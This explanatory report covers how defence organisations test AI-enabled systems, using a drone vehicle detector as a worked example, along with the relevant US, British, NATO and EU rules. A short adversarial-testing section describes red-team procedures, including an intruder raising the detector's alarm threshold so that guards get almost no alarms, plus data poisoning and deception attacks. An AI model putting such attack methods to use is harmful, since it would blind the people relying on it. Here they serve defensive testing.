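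In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (2021), Erin Lanus, Laura Freeman and colleagues adapted the measure to compare two data sets. They count the combinations that occur in the new data but not in the training data, and divide by the total number of combinations in the new data. In a snowless month, the base's own images might contain 16 pairings. Two of them, night with haze and motorcycle with haze, are missing from the training data, so the difference is 2 / 16, or 12.5 per cent. The missing pairings are more useful than the percentage because they show which images the base should collect.

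A single image is enough to count a pairing as present, so high coverage doesn't mean the model has had enough examples. As with pairwise tests, a three-way combination can still be missing, such as motorcycles in haze at night. The method also needs labels for the conditions, which old recordings may not have. Another JATIC tool, DataEval, looks for statistical differences between operational and training data, according to OpenTeams, a software company. Such a comparison can flag conditions nobody thought to list, but the base may still not know what to photograph.

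### Testing against an adversary

Testers need separate methods for an opponent who looks for the detector's weak points. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure, similar to a red-team exercise, from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. An independent team agrees on its goals and limits with the system's owners, gathers information, and looks for places where someone could influence the model. It then tries to exploit what it finds and reports the effect on the system's purpose, with possible mitigations.

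Smith and colleagues want the team to be independent so that its members don't have to fear for their careers or their relations with the developers, the same concern that led Congress to create DOT&E. They also want it to include specialists in attacks on AI models. But the team should start with simpler attacks. An intruder who can change the detector's configuration file could raise the score needed for an alarm from 0.5 to 0.99. The model would work exactly as before, but the guards would get almost no alarms.

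For attacks on the model itself, JATIC offers HEART, a library with a selection of known attack methods and guides for testers. Results depend on how strong an attack the testers allow. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes an experiment in which Faddi and colleagues (2025) attacked a small image classifier with disturbances of planned strengths while retraining it. Accuracy could fall and then recover as the training adapted. Measurements over several strengths and rounds of training are therefore more useful than one score after one attack.

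Testers can't apply the zero-failure formula to 45 failed attacks as they would to successful flights, because a real attacker won't choose at random from the same list. He may discard all 45 and spend a month developing another.

### An experiment with 1,458 scenarios

Few published experiments vary faults in the data, the model and the computers together. In the largest one covered here, *FAIR*, Zeng, Lourentzou and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system for factory machines that print electronic circuits. The system uses sensor readings, such as gas flow and vibration, to predict whether a circuit will meet its specification.

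The researchers started with 95 real samples, generated more by computer, and simulated five printing machines. They put three models for each machine on a network of five small computers and a central server. They then varied seven factors:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Sensors contaminated or failed | 0, 10 or 20 per cent |
| Noise in the signal | Low or high |
| Change in the distribution of inputs | None, low or high |
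| Ratio of faulty to good products | 40/60, 25/75 or 10/90 |
| Models giving the same answer to every input | 0, 1 or 2 of 3 |
| Failed computers | 0, 1 or 2 of 5 |
| Disrupted communication channels | 0, 1 or 2 of 5 |

A full factorial design with six three-level factors and one two-level factor has 3⁶ × 2 = 1,458 combinations. The system carried out five tasks for each combination, at most two of them under hazard conditions, for a total of 7,290 tasks.

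Zeng and colleagues tested whether another AI model could diagnose the cause of a problem from the prediction scores for each task and records of processor use, temperature, memory and network traffic. They measured its success by the F1 score, which combines the share of diagnoses that were right with the share of real faults it found, and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.95 for faulty models, 0.94 for an unusual ratio of products, 0.90 for sensor faults and 0.89 for changed inputs, but only 0.70 for noise. The three methods they compared it with also did worst on noise.

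They demonstrated recovery in two cases. In one, they replaced corrupted data with data from a similar machine, and the system's performance returned to 82 per cent of its earlier level after a failure lasting about 11 minutes. In the other, they replaced faulty models with those of a similar machine, and performance returned to 90 per cent after about 12 minutes.

In a second analysis, *Robust Analysis for Resilient AI System*, Wang, Jin and Kang (2025) found that any failed computer or communication channel stopped the AI system completely. They dropped those settings, which left 162 of the 1,458 combinations. A few pilot runs could have shown that the design would reveal little by crossing a total failure with every level of sensor noise.

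Wang and colleagues also found that extreme results distorted ordinary regression, the usual way to estimate how much each factor matters. Their alternative gives each result a weight proportional to e^(−αr²/2), where r is its distance from the prediction in standard deviations and α sets how strongly the method discounts unusual results. With α = 0.5, a result four standard deviations away gets less than 2 per cent of the weight of one that fits exactly. The method predicted both running time and F1 better than two alternatives in 100 random splits of the data. Military testers should use it with care and list the results with the lowest weights separately in the test report, since these may be the failures that would lose a mission.

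Varying data faults, model faults and hardware faults in one plan also suits defence. The warning about noise applies too, and suggests that a system may have trouble telling a poor image from other causes of lower accuracy. The diagnosis scores don't apply, because the factory's diagnostic model was given the accuracy of each batch of predictions, whereas a drone's crew rarely learns what was on the road. Borrowing data won't work at the base either, because clear pictures of another road don't show who is coming up this one. The experiment also had no intelligent opponent and no operators who might lose trust in the system.

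### Mixing cheap and expensive trials

The base will have to draw one conclusion from many simulated results and few flights. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) calls the degree of realism in a test its fidelity, and uses the example of a drone system that detects and tracks people and vehicles. The team varied fidelity by blurring video, by flying two drones with cameras of different quality, and by comparing video-game scenes with combat footage. Even the simpler tests gave useful clues, such as an error map showing that most missed or incorrect detections in one case lay near the edges of the picture.

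The paper proposes that developers share summaries like this map when they can't share their data, and that testers record how each test differs from real use. But it only outlines how to combine the evidence, and gives no tested procedure for merging simulated and live results into one estimate.

Statisticians have a simple method that shows what would be necessary. Testers simulate many approaches, fly a few, and simulate those same few. They then calculate

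estimate = detection rate in all simulations + (live rate − simulated rate for the same approaches).

Suppose the detector finds 70 per cent of vehicles in 1,000 simulated approaches. In 20 flights it finds 11 vehicles, or 55 per cent. In simulations of the same 20 flights it finds 13, or 65 per cent. The combined estimate is 70 + (55 − 65) = 60 per cent.

The benefit depends on how often simulation and flight agree about the same approach. If all 11 approaches with live detections also produced detections in simulation, only two of the 20 approaches gave different results. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, is then about 7 percentage points, compared with 11 for the flights alone. The base would need about 50 flights to do as well without simulation. But if six approaches gave different results, the standard error would be 12 points, and the testers would do better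 to ignore the simulation, however many runs it included.

### A test matrix for the drone

The base can now plan its live trial. The test matrix combines the three condition levels from the risk analysis with two types of vehicle, a car or a truck, and two arrivals, alone or behind another vehicle. The trial varies the arrival because the hazard analysis showed that the drone might follow the first vehicle and miss the second. The matrix has 12 combinations, with most runs on hazy nights.

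| Condition | Car alone | Truck alone | Car behind another vehicle | Truck behind another vehicle | Total runs | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Haze by day | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Haze at night | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 28 | 3 |

The detector passes if it stays within the limit on missed vehicles in every row and raises no more than five false alarms on any night. Without the rule on false alarms, a detector that sounded continuously would pass. Each row includes enough vehicles to show at least 80 per cent detection with at least 80 per cent confidence. On hazy nights, for example, a detector with a true miss rate of 20 per cent has a 16 per cent chance of missing three or fewer of 28 vehicles.

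The plan would probably reject a good detector. One that misses only 10 per cent of vehicles in every condition has a 43 per cent chance of passing in clear air, 51 per cent in daytime haze and 69 per cent in night haze, so its chance of passing all three is 15 per cent. Allowing 16 misses in 100 runs per condition would raise that chance to about 94 per cent, but the base would have to arrange 300 approaches instead of 52. The commander has to decide whether rejecting a good detector would be worse than arranging the extra flights.

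A pass would also leave much unknown. The system could pass even if all three misses permitted on hazy nights were trucks behind another vehicle, a group of only seven. The matrix doesn't include snow, rain or a dirty lens, so a pass gives no evidence about those conditions. If all 28 night runs take place on two nights, they are not independent, and the stated confidence is too high. The drivers follow the testers' schedule, so they won't look for the refuelling gap as an attacker would.

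If the developers later retrain the detector, the testers can repeat the image tests in an afternoon, but they need new flights to claim that its live performance is the same. If they have time for only a few flights, they should fly on hazy nights first and include vehicles that are following other vehicles.

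## How defence organisations wrote rules for testing AI

A 2023 National Academies study found that the old test sequence was unsuited to AI and that the US Air Force had not developed a standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems. The service therefore had no settled procedure for testing a detector like the one at the base, or for retesting it after a change. The study recommended continuous testing from design through field use, and a general or senior civilian to champion AI testing across the service.

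Between April 2024 and September 2025, the Pentagon published frameworks, a manual and two guidebooks for all the services. These documents are not equally binding, since test policies require a course of action while guidance is generally optional (GAO, *Weapon Systems Testing*, 2025).

| Document | Testing it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| The AI office's frameworks, April 2024 | Models, complete systems, their users and operations | Advice |
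| Manual 5000.101, December 2024 | Operational and live-fire testing | Binding, with many optional parts |
| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems, February 2025 | Developmental testing | Advice |
| Guidebook on autonomous systems, September 2025 | Mainly developmental testing | Advice |

Live-fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how well its weapons destroy their targets.

### The AI office's frameworks

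The frameworks came from CDAO, the Pentagon office behind the JATIC tools. They divide testing into four areas: the model, its integration into a system, the people who work with it, and operations. For the base's drone, testers would count missed vehicles on stored images, run the model on the drone's own processor, watch how the guards use its alarms, and then test whole patrols.

CDAO can advise on testing but does not approve the test plans of major programmes. The frameworks have had some influence through the research and engineering office. Its February 2025 guidebook has a section on them, with a table of recommended actions for the human side of testing.

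### What Manual 5000.101 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December, sets the binding rules on operational testing. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the base's detector did. It does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but DOT&E intends to add both when test procedures mature.

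The manual therefore covers the drone's detector but not an analysts' assistant built on a language model. The assistant would still come under Instruction 5000.98, the general rule on operational testing, but no procedures written for AI would apply to it. This omission matters more now than in 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, lists agentic AI among the Pentagon projects it examined, and AI agents usually run on generative models.

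For the systems it does cover, the manual requires programmes to have a plan for managing and validating their data, and to evaluate the model inside the complete system, with its hardware and its users. It lists tests of the model on its own, including its behaviour under attack, among the things that operational and live-fire testing "may include".

This order of priorities suits operational testing, but a team that skips the cheap tests on stored images will learn little about rare conditions. The programme's test strategy must at least include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall (the share of real vehicles the model finds), so a developer can't omit the model's performance from the documents entirely.

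The rules on data are more exact, and distinguish four sets.

| Data set | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | To teach the model | Developers and testers |
| Validation | To adjust the model's settings during development | Developers and testers |
| Test | To find the finished model's abilities and limits | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | To judge how the model would perform in operations | Testers only |

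Testers use the fourth set to avoid overestimating the model's performance. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of the detector, each with a true detection rate of 80 per cent, and tests each on 100 vehicles. Chance alone would spread the scores with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the best of 20 independent scores would average about 87 per cent. If all the versions are tested on the same 100 vehicles, their scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes the overestimate smaller, but the best score will still tend to be too high. Testers avoid this problem by testing the chosen version on images that were not used to choose it.

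The independent set must represent operations and include examples unlike those in the training data. For the base, these might be images of motorcycles in haze, which the training data lacked. The set may contain synthetic images, so the earlier warning about simulated haze also applies. The programme manager must work with the test organisations to set up a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the test data. The manual does not define who may fill this role. If the agent worked for the developer, the data would have little real independence.

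Operational testers must also define what counts as adequate testing. One example in the manual is a measure that compares the combinations of features in the test data with those in the operational environment, much like the coverage measure that Lanus and colleagues adapted. The manual sets no minimum detection rate, number of trials or level of confidence, so two programmes could meet its requirements with very different amounts of evidence.

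### Degraded conditions and mission risk

Several duties in the manual concern conditions worse than those on a clear test day:

- Test organisations must combine live trials with simulation so that they can explore failures and degraded states safely.
- Their plans must allow for conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits, such as poisoned data.
- Live-fire testing must include data poisoning, attempts to deceive the model, and attempts to extract information from it.
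- Testers must evaluate the consequences of possible errors and weaknesses in the system.

Operational testers also assess how well users can predict what the system will do, including after it leaves its operating envelope, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour in time to react. At the base, testers would check whether the guards notice when haze has made the detector unreliable.

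None of these duties specifies haze or any other weather condition, so whether the trial includes hazy nights depends on which risks the programme identifies. The test strategy must draw on a mission-based risk assessment, which test organisations also use to decide when to review again whether a system is ready for testing.

The manual doesn't prescribe how to do the assessment. A team could use the Army's links between attributes and tasks, STPA, or a risk matrix. It could also rank conditions by their misses in ordinary traffic and overlook an attacker who waits for a hazy night. A reviewer therefore has to read the assessment, not just check that it is in the file.

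### What the developmental guidebooks add

Developers make many of the choices that decide how a system handles haze before it reaches operational testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government test teams on that earlier period. Its premise is that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in an input can change the output, a model may have hundreds of millions of internal numbers, and developers change their systems quickly, so testers find it hard to generalise from any one test.

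One of its remedies is to bring testers in while developers are still building the model, so that they can keep evaluating the technology with the mission in mind as it changes. Testers should also help write requirements that a practical test programme can check, and explain what the system can't do to the people who plan how troops will use it. If early tests show that the detector fails in thick haze, planners can add a road patrol before anyone buys the drones.

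Another remedy is to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system has a certain property. An engineer might prove that the detector will still mark a truck in a given image as long as no pixel's brightness changes by more than 5 units. The proof covers every possible change within that limit, which no number of trials could do. But in the earlier calculation, haze raised the truck's brightness by 108 units, from 60 to 168, so this proof would give the base no assurance about haze. Formal methods can add to flight tests here but can't replace them.

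The guidebook left a fuller treatment of generative AI, reinforcement learning and the tester's role in risk management to later editions. It also supports continuing to validate learning systems after they are fielded, but cannot require it.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) applies to military systems that act physically and independently. It excludes decision aids and the automation of single tasks in systems that people operate. A drone steered by a crew would probably fall outside it, even with an AI detector on board, but the guidebook would apply if the drone itself chose which vehicle to follow.

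Autonomy makes that choice harder. The guidebook warns that when no operator is in continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user towards the designer, developer and tester. Requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow or impossible to test. For example, the requirement "follow suspicious vehicles" gives a tester no way to judge whether a drone was right to leave a truck and follow a car.

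For degraded conditions, the guidebook covers adversarial testing, failure path testing and automated searches for the boundaries of good performance. In a boundary search, testers look for the point at which behaviour changes. If the drone finds trucks reliably at 8 kilometres' visibility but misses most of them at 4, the testers try 6, then 5 or 7, halving the gap each time. In flight, they would need several approaches at each setting, because a single miss could be bad luck.

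For mission risk, the guidebook recommends breaking down the mission and the system, then testing in repeated rounds that add evidence as the system develops. This sequence includes testing after acceptance. The guidebook also recommends certifying a system for particular tasks. The drone might first be approved to watch the road in clear air, then in haze after more flights. These recommendations are advisory, as the guidebook states that it "is not a directive".

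### A retrained detector under the American rules

Suppose the drone is in service and belongs to a programme on DOT&E's oversight list. After the first winter, the developer retrains the detector on images from hazy nights. Different people carry out the duties and make the choices that follow.

| Who | Duty | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Have criteria that trigger new tests after fielding, and give testers the training data and model specifications | What the criteria are |
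| Developmental testers | None in these AI documents; the February guidebook advises continuing evaluation | Which old conditions to test again |
| Operational test agency | Support the evaluation of any change in the drone's effectiveness or suitability, using data kept out of training | Whether stored images are enough or a crew must fly |
| Live-fire test organisation | Include data poisoning and deception when it tests | How to attack the new version |
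| DOT&E | Review the test strategy and plans | Whether to approve an exception |

The manual requires test plans to state when and how often developers train the models, and what testing each retraining needs. It does not require a new operational test after every retraining; each programme uses its own criteria to decide whether one is needed.

A badly chosen criterion can miss a serious loss. Take the earlier detector that found 70 per cent of vehicles in haze and 91.9 per cent overall on a test set made up mostly of clear images. Suppose a retrained version finds 96 per cent in clear air but only 55 per cent in haze, and still finds 40 per cent in snow. Its overall rate is

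0.90 × 96 + 0.08 × 55 + 0.02 × 40 = 91.6 per cent.

If the plan requires new test flights only when overall accuracy falls by 2 points, a smaller fall won't trigger them, even if misses in haze have risen by half. A separate criterion for each condition would catch the change. The programme manager, who has the career incentives that the National Research Council described, writes these criteria into the plan. DOT&E's review provides a check on the manager's choices for programmes on its list.

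The base's live trial included 28 approaches in haze at night, and their recordings would be ideal for retraining. But the independent test set must not share any images with the training data. If the developer trains on all 28 recordings, the testers have to fly new approaches on hazy nights. They could instead reserve some of the recordings at the start, but the system would then gain less from retraining.

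Once the new version is in use, test organisations must support monitoring, for example with automatic alerts or a way to return to an earlier version. They must also make "timely detection of data drift" possible, but the manual does not define "timely". At the base, the guards could record each vehicle that reached the gate without an alarm. Suppose 50 vehicles come each month, the detector normally misses 10 per cent, and the guards call the testers after any month with 10 or more misses. They would call the testers unnecessarily in about one month in 40. If the miss rate doubled to 20 per cent, they would have a 56 per cent chance of noticing in the first month and 80 per cent by the end of the second. Taking a month or two to notice may be acceptable for farm traffic but far too slow during an attack.

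The manual also refers testers to the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit. The toolkit's life-cycle advice, in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, recommends watching for misuse and for operators losing their own skills, as well as for changes in the data. Guards who have relied on alarms for a year may have become worse at watching the road, so returning to the old arrangements might not make the site as safe as it was before.

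Stricter rules would apply if the drone carried a weapon and selected or engaged targets with some autonomy. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires changes made after initial operational testing to be verified and tested again, including regression tests to show that critical safety features have not been weakened. For a surveillance drone, the programme's criteria determine whether a change requires retesting.

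### Whether the rules still stand

In November 2025, the Department of Defense's official list, *DoD Manuals & Publications*, still showed Manual 5000.101 with its original date and no amendments. In June 2026, the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* still listed the manual's parent, Instruction 5000.98, and the February 2025 guidebook. These records support treating the documents as current in mid-2026, but the evidence for the manual after November 2025 is indirect and doesn't rule out a later change.

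The older rules on developmental testing were also still in use. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual that took effect in February, draws its authority from Instruction 5000.89 of 2020. The research and engineering office is revising that instruction, according to GAO. The existing version requires testers to help plan the acquisition of software programmes and those on a fast route called the middle tier, but not of major weapon programmes, where much of the money goes. A draft revision would involve testers in the requirements, the acquisition strategy and the contract, making some of the guidebook's advice on early involvement mandatory.

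A rule can also stay on the list but not bind a particular programme. The manual lets DOT&E approve exceptions and deviations for systems it oversees, and a programme can depart from the guidebooks without an exception. Pressure to do less testing has grown since the documents appeared. In November 2025 the defence secretary ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline requirements, and the AI strategy of January 2026 put speed first.

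### British, NATO and European rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main directive on AI, *JSP 936: Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024, a month before the American Manual 5000.101. British defence publications of this kind put binding direction in a first part and guidance in a second, so testers can tell requirements from advice more easily than in the American manual, where "must" and "may" can be a paragraph apart. The British directive is also broader, covering governance, safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life, whereas the American manual is for operational and live-fire testers. A UK test and evaluation strategy followed in January 2026.

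NATO's 2021 AI strategy sets out general principles. Under its reliability principle, AI applications should have well-defined uses and be tested and assured within those uses throughout their lives. The American manual defines "reliable" in almost the same words, but the NATO principle does not include the manual's separate test data or required monitoring plan. Member states remain responsible for testing their own systems.

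The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Member states can use the European Defence Agency's publications on trustworthy AI in defence, including a 2025 white paper, but do not have to follow them. If a European force retrained the base's detector, its national rules and its contract with the developer would therefore determine who had to test the detector again.

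### Whether programmes comply

GAO examined the acquisition and test strategies of eight American weapon programmes and found no evidence that they had applied GAO's leading practices for product development. These practices overlap with the 2025 guidebooks' advice and include early involvement of testers, repeated rounds of testing and regular feedback from users. Both guidebooks treat developmental testing as a continuous activity that starts when planners identify a mission need. GAO reported that this approach was neither in policy nor adopted in practice across the department. However, the audit began in August 2023, and some of the programmes' documents may be older than the guidebooks.

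The October 2026 audit surveyed officials from 10 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not rules. Some of the projects were also at an early stage.

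Neither audit measured compliance with Manual 5000.101. The three answers about monitoring are the closest evidence, because the manual requires a monitoring plan in the test strategy of every system it covers. But the survey does not show which of the three projects the manual covered, or whether they had reached the stage of writing a test strategy. Their answers suggest that the projects may be poorly prepared, but don't establish a breach.

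## Testing whether a system recovers from degradation

If monitoring shows that the base's detector has begun to miss trucks, someone has to find the cause, switch to another way of watching the road, and check that the change has worked. Between 2024 and 2026 some testers began to assume that fielded models would degrade, and to plan tests of these steps as well as monitoring. *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026), a summary from the Systems Engineering Research Center, a Pentagon-funded network of universities, says that research and defence guidance have largely left out the period between a drop in an AI system's performance and the arrival of a re-engineered system.

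### Performance over time

A robustness test measures how far performance falls when conditions change. A resilience test also tracks performance after the fall, producing a curve over time. Testers can summarise the curve with four numbers: the size of the drop, the delay before anyone notices it, the time the system then takes to recover, and the level at which performance settles.

Suppose the base compares two complete systems, each with its own detector, crew and procedures. Both find 95 per cent of vehicles until a sandstorm scratches the camera lens.

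| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate after the storm | 85% | 60% |
| Delay before the crew notices | The crew never notices | 3 days |
| Time to replace the lens | – | 1 day |
| Final detection rate | 85% | 93% |

The loss over a period is the area between the old level and the curve. Over 30 days, in percentage points multiplied by days, it is

System A: 10 × 30 = 300

System B: 35 × 4 + 2 × 26 = 192.

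With two vehicles a day, the storm makes system A miss six more vehicles and system B about four more. System A is more robust, but system B is more resilient and loses less over the month. Most of B's loss comes before the repair. If its crew took ten days to notice instead of three, the loss would be 35 × 11 + 2 × 19 = 423, which is more than A's.

The area doesn't show when the losses occur. An attacker who saw the storm would attack in the first four days, when system B misses 40 per cent of vehicles and system A only 15. The commander may therefore also want a limit on how long detection stays low, such as no more than one day below 80 per cent.

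British financial regulators already require firms to set impact tolerances, which limit how long a disruption to an important service can last. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, points out that a model that answers promptly but wrongly does not breach a limit on downtime. In Shelby's example, a lender starts using a credit model on a new group of customers, and its decisions get worse while the service remains available by every measure. The remedy is to measure error as well as downtime, and to set in advance how much error counts as failure.

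### How much degradation a system can absorb

Before testing recovery, the base needs to know how much degradation the system can take before it needs to recover. *Resilience Quantification and Its Support for Operational Resilience* (Matei and Zhenirovskyy, 2026) calls this the resilience capacity and rates each kind of degradation from 0 (none) to 1 (complete failure). The capacity is the set of all combinations of ratings at which the system still meets every requirement, and the volume of that set is a measure of resilience.

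For example, the drone might face haze and skipped video frames. If it meets its requirements whenever the two ratings add up to 0.8 or less, the acceptable combinations form a triangle with an area of 0.8 × 0.8 / 2 = 0.32. The system can tolerate 32 per cent of the possible combinations. This figure isn't its chance of success, because light haze may be far more common than a failed processor.

Finding the edge of this region takes many simulations. Matei and Zhenirovskyy avoided some of them by using the rule that a system that works at one level of degradation also works at every milder level. They then trained a classifier to predict which combinations were acceptable, and chose each new test where its prediction was least certain. On a simulated factory line, after 1,281 tests, the classifier correctly classified 82 per cent of new combinations, compared with 50 per cent for a method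 based on random sampling. After 2,561 tests, the figures were 90 and 71 per cent.

The rule may fail for a system with a fallback. If the base switches on its ground radar only in thick haze, the detector could miss more trucks in moderate haze, when it works alone. Testers should therefore run extra trials just short of the level that triggers the fallback.

### From FOREST to FAIREST

The best-documented American work on testing recovery began in cybersecurity. The Pentagon was worried about cyber attacks and insider threats, as Sherburne, Clifford and colleagues explain in *The “FOREST” Concept and Meta‐Model for Lifecycle Evaluation of Resilience*. McDermott, Clifford and colleagues (2022), in *Framework for Operational Resilience in Engineering and System Test (FOREST) Part I*, treated resilience as a function of the system, like steering or communication, so that engineers can write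 requirements for it and testers can check it while the system is under attack. The researchers had cyber attacks in mind but intended the method for any kind of disruption. They applied it to a fictional system called Silverfish in *Framework for Operational Resilience in Engineering and System Test (FOREST) Part II* (2022).

FOREST divides recovery into parts small enough to test, called Testable Resilience Efficacy Elements, or TREEs. Peter Beling of Virginia Tech gave examples in SERC's *Test and Evaluation for Cyberattack Resilience* (2023). One element covers sensing an attack and informing the operators, and others cover the operators' roles and expected performance, the choice of response, and retesting after the event. Slides from SERC (2023) also separate technology, processes, data, operators and decisions. At the base, examining these separately could show that the radar works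 but no one on the night shift has the authority to switch it on.

SERC's *Measurable Requirements for Operational Resilience* (2022) describes a project to apply FOREST to a real Pentagon programme. The researchers planned to identify the functions whose loss would require recovery, analyse them with a security version of STPA, and define measures that testers could use. They called existing measures of resilience immature.

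Virginia Tech then adapted FOREST to AI. SERC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (December 2025) introduces the adapted version, FAIREST. Emma Meno led the work, and the Pentagon's developmental test office sponsored it. FAIREST helps testers plan how to test resilience and survival under cyber attack, so that a programme has evidence earlier in development.

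FAIREST starts with a taxonomy of disturbances, which it calls catalysts. It divides them into adversarial ones, such as poisoned training data, and non-adversarial ones, such as haze, and lists attributes for each. Testers can use the taxonomy to choose factors for a designed experiment or hazards for a risk assessment. Whether a disturbance is adversarial also affects recovery at the base, since the crew can wait for haze to clear, but an attacker may continue until someone stops him.

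The method has three phases: resilience planning, resilient response, and human-AI teaming. Its elements run across the phases and connect with one another, so testers don't have to work through them in order. SERC's 2026 summary lists eight testable requirements, which the table pairs with possible tests at the invented base.

| FAIREST requirement | A possible test at the base |
|---|---|
| Degradation detection | Fit a scratched lens and time how long the system takes to raise an alert |
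| Root cause attribution | Check whether the crew can tell a scratched lens from haze or a faulty update |
| Response | Time the switch from camera to radar |
| Evaluation | Drive trucks up the road to see whether the switch has restored detection |
| Operator confidence | Compare the guards' trust in the alarms with the alarms' accuracy |
| Operator readiness | Call a drill at night with guards who have not rehearsed that week |
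| Execution assurance | Confirm that the radar really started when the guard pressed the button |
| Retesting | Repeat the earlier trials after the repair |

The abstract of the December report mentions nine process elements, but the summary has eight requirements. SERC's public descriptions don't explain the difference. One element may produce no requirement of its own, or the summary may combine two.

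A Pentagon briefing on cyber testing sets out some of the same steps. Systems should determine the cause of an anomaly and report enough about it for someone to correct it during the mission. In the version CSIAC published, the report may go to a "non-person entity", meaning that software could make the correction.

### The simulated minefield

The Virginia Tech team demonstrated FAIREST in a simulation in which several machines crossed a minefield and visibility dropped. Machines using a strategy designed with FAIREST met fewer mines than those using a degraded model. SERC's summary doesn't give the number of mines, the number of runs or the crossing times. A slower, more cautious route would also meet fewer mines, so it's unclear how large the benefit was or whether the machines took longer to cross. The simulation also compared a planned response with no planned response, so it can't show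 whether FAIREST leads to better responses than another planning method would. The researchers left setting pass marks and simulating cyber attacks to future work.

Meno also led a student competition based on a simulated minefield crossing, Operation Safe Passage, but SERC's summaries do not say whether FAIREST used the same simulation. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Systems Engineering* (Saliba, 2025) describes how drones survey the ground, an AI model and a human specialist estimate where the mines are, and ground vehicles clear a path for troops. The organisers supplied mine detectors that they had trained in conditions that did not fully match the simulated terrain. Like a unit in the field, the teams could not retrain them.

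The University of Virginia team could still change how it used the detectors. According to INCOSE's systems engineering magazine, *INSIGHT* (2026), the team trained its route planner to avoid squares where the detector was right less than half the time, and measured risk as the share of moves into such squares. For a unit with a weak detector, avoiding the conditions in which it fails may be the quickest way to recover.

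### Noticing a loss without the right answers

Each of these responses begins when someone notices that performance has fallen. A drone crew may not learn what was on the road until days later, if ever, so engineers look for indirect signs of a decline.

Input-shift tests compare recent inputs with those from the original trials. Suppose 30 per cent of the images in the base's trials had a contrast below 50 on some scale, and 60 per cent of yesterday's images do, a gap of 30 percentage points. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard method, measures the largest such gap at any level of contrast. With 1,000 old images and 100 new ones, a gap above about 14 points would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, so a 30-point gap means the images have almost certainly changed.

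The images can change without a loss of accuracy. With 10,000 images in each set, a gap of 2 points sets off the test, although it might make no difference to detection. Frames from one flight also resemble each other, which makes chance gaps larger than the formula predicts. The base would do better to set its alarm at the contrast at which detection began to fall in earlier trials. These tests also won't reveal missiles hidden in ordinary farm trucks.

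Engineers can also monitor the model's confidence. If its average confidence was 92 per cent in the trials and is now 85, something has probably changed. But the new average is a poor estimate of accuracy, because models tend to become overconfident on damaged images. When a detector misses a vehicle, there is usually no recorded confidence score for it, so misses usually don't lower the average. If haze hides all but the nearest trucks, average confidence may even rise.

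### Checking 27 vehicles

Sampled human checks measure accuracy directly, as long as people sample the right things. Guards who review only the detector's alarms will find false alarms but no missed trucks. They can find missed trucks by reviewing random images, but this is slow. If one image in 100 shows a vehicle, they have to look through about 2,700 images to find 27 that do. The base's gate log is quicker to use because it records every vehicle that arrived, whether or not the detector marked it.

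Suppose the detector normally finds 95 per cent of vehicles, and the commander wants to know if that falls to 80 per cent. The guards check 27 confirmed vehicles and raise the alarm if the detector missed four or more. If m is the miss rate, the probability of exactly k misses is

P(k) = C(27, k) × mᵏ × (1 − m)²⁷⁻ᵏ,

where C(27, k) is the number of ways to choose k vehicles from 27. Adding up the probabilities for four or more misses gives 4 per cent when m is 0.05 and 82 per cent when m is 0.20. The first figure is the chance of a false alarm, and the second is the chance of noticing the fall.

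| Alarm after | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more misses | 15% | 93% |
| 4 or more misses | 4% | 82% |
| 5 or more misses | 1% | 65% |

At two confirmed vehicles a day, a batch of 27 takes two weeks. In that time, a detector that finds 80 per cent of vehicles will miss five or six on average, about four more than usual. Two checks together have a 97 per cent chance of catching the fall, but they take four weeks. The guards can report a fourth miss without waiting for the batch to end, so they would discover within two days that a detector had stopped working. A limit of four misses would also produce about one false alarm every ten months.

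The base could shorten the wait by making its own confirmed cases. If a patrol drove up the road seven times a day, the guards would have nine cases a day and finish a batch in three days. The patrol would need to vary the vehicle and the hour, because a detector that always recognises the same truck at noon could still be missing motorcycles at night.

### Fallback modes and runtime assurance

Once someone has noticed the problem, the system needs a safer way to operate. In runtime assurance, a monitor watches a complex controller while it runs and hands control to a simpler, trusted one before the situation becomes dangerous. For example, US Air Force F-16 fighters have had an automatic ground-collision system since 2014. When it calculates that the pilot is about to hit the ground, it takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and climbs.

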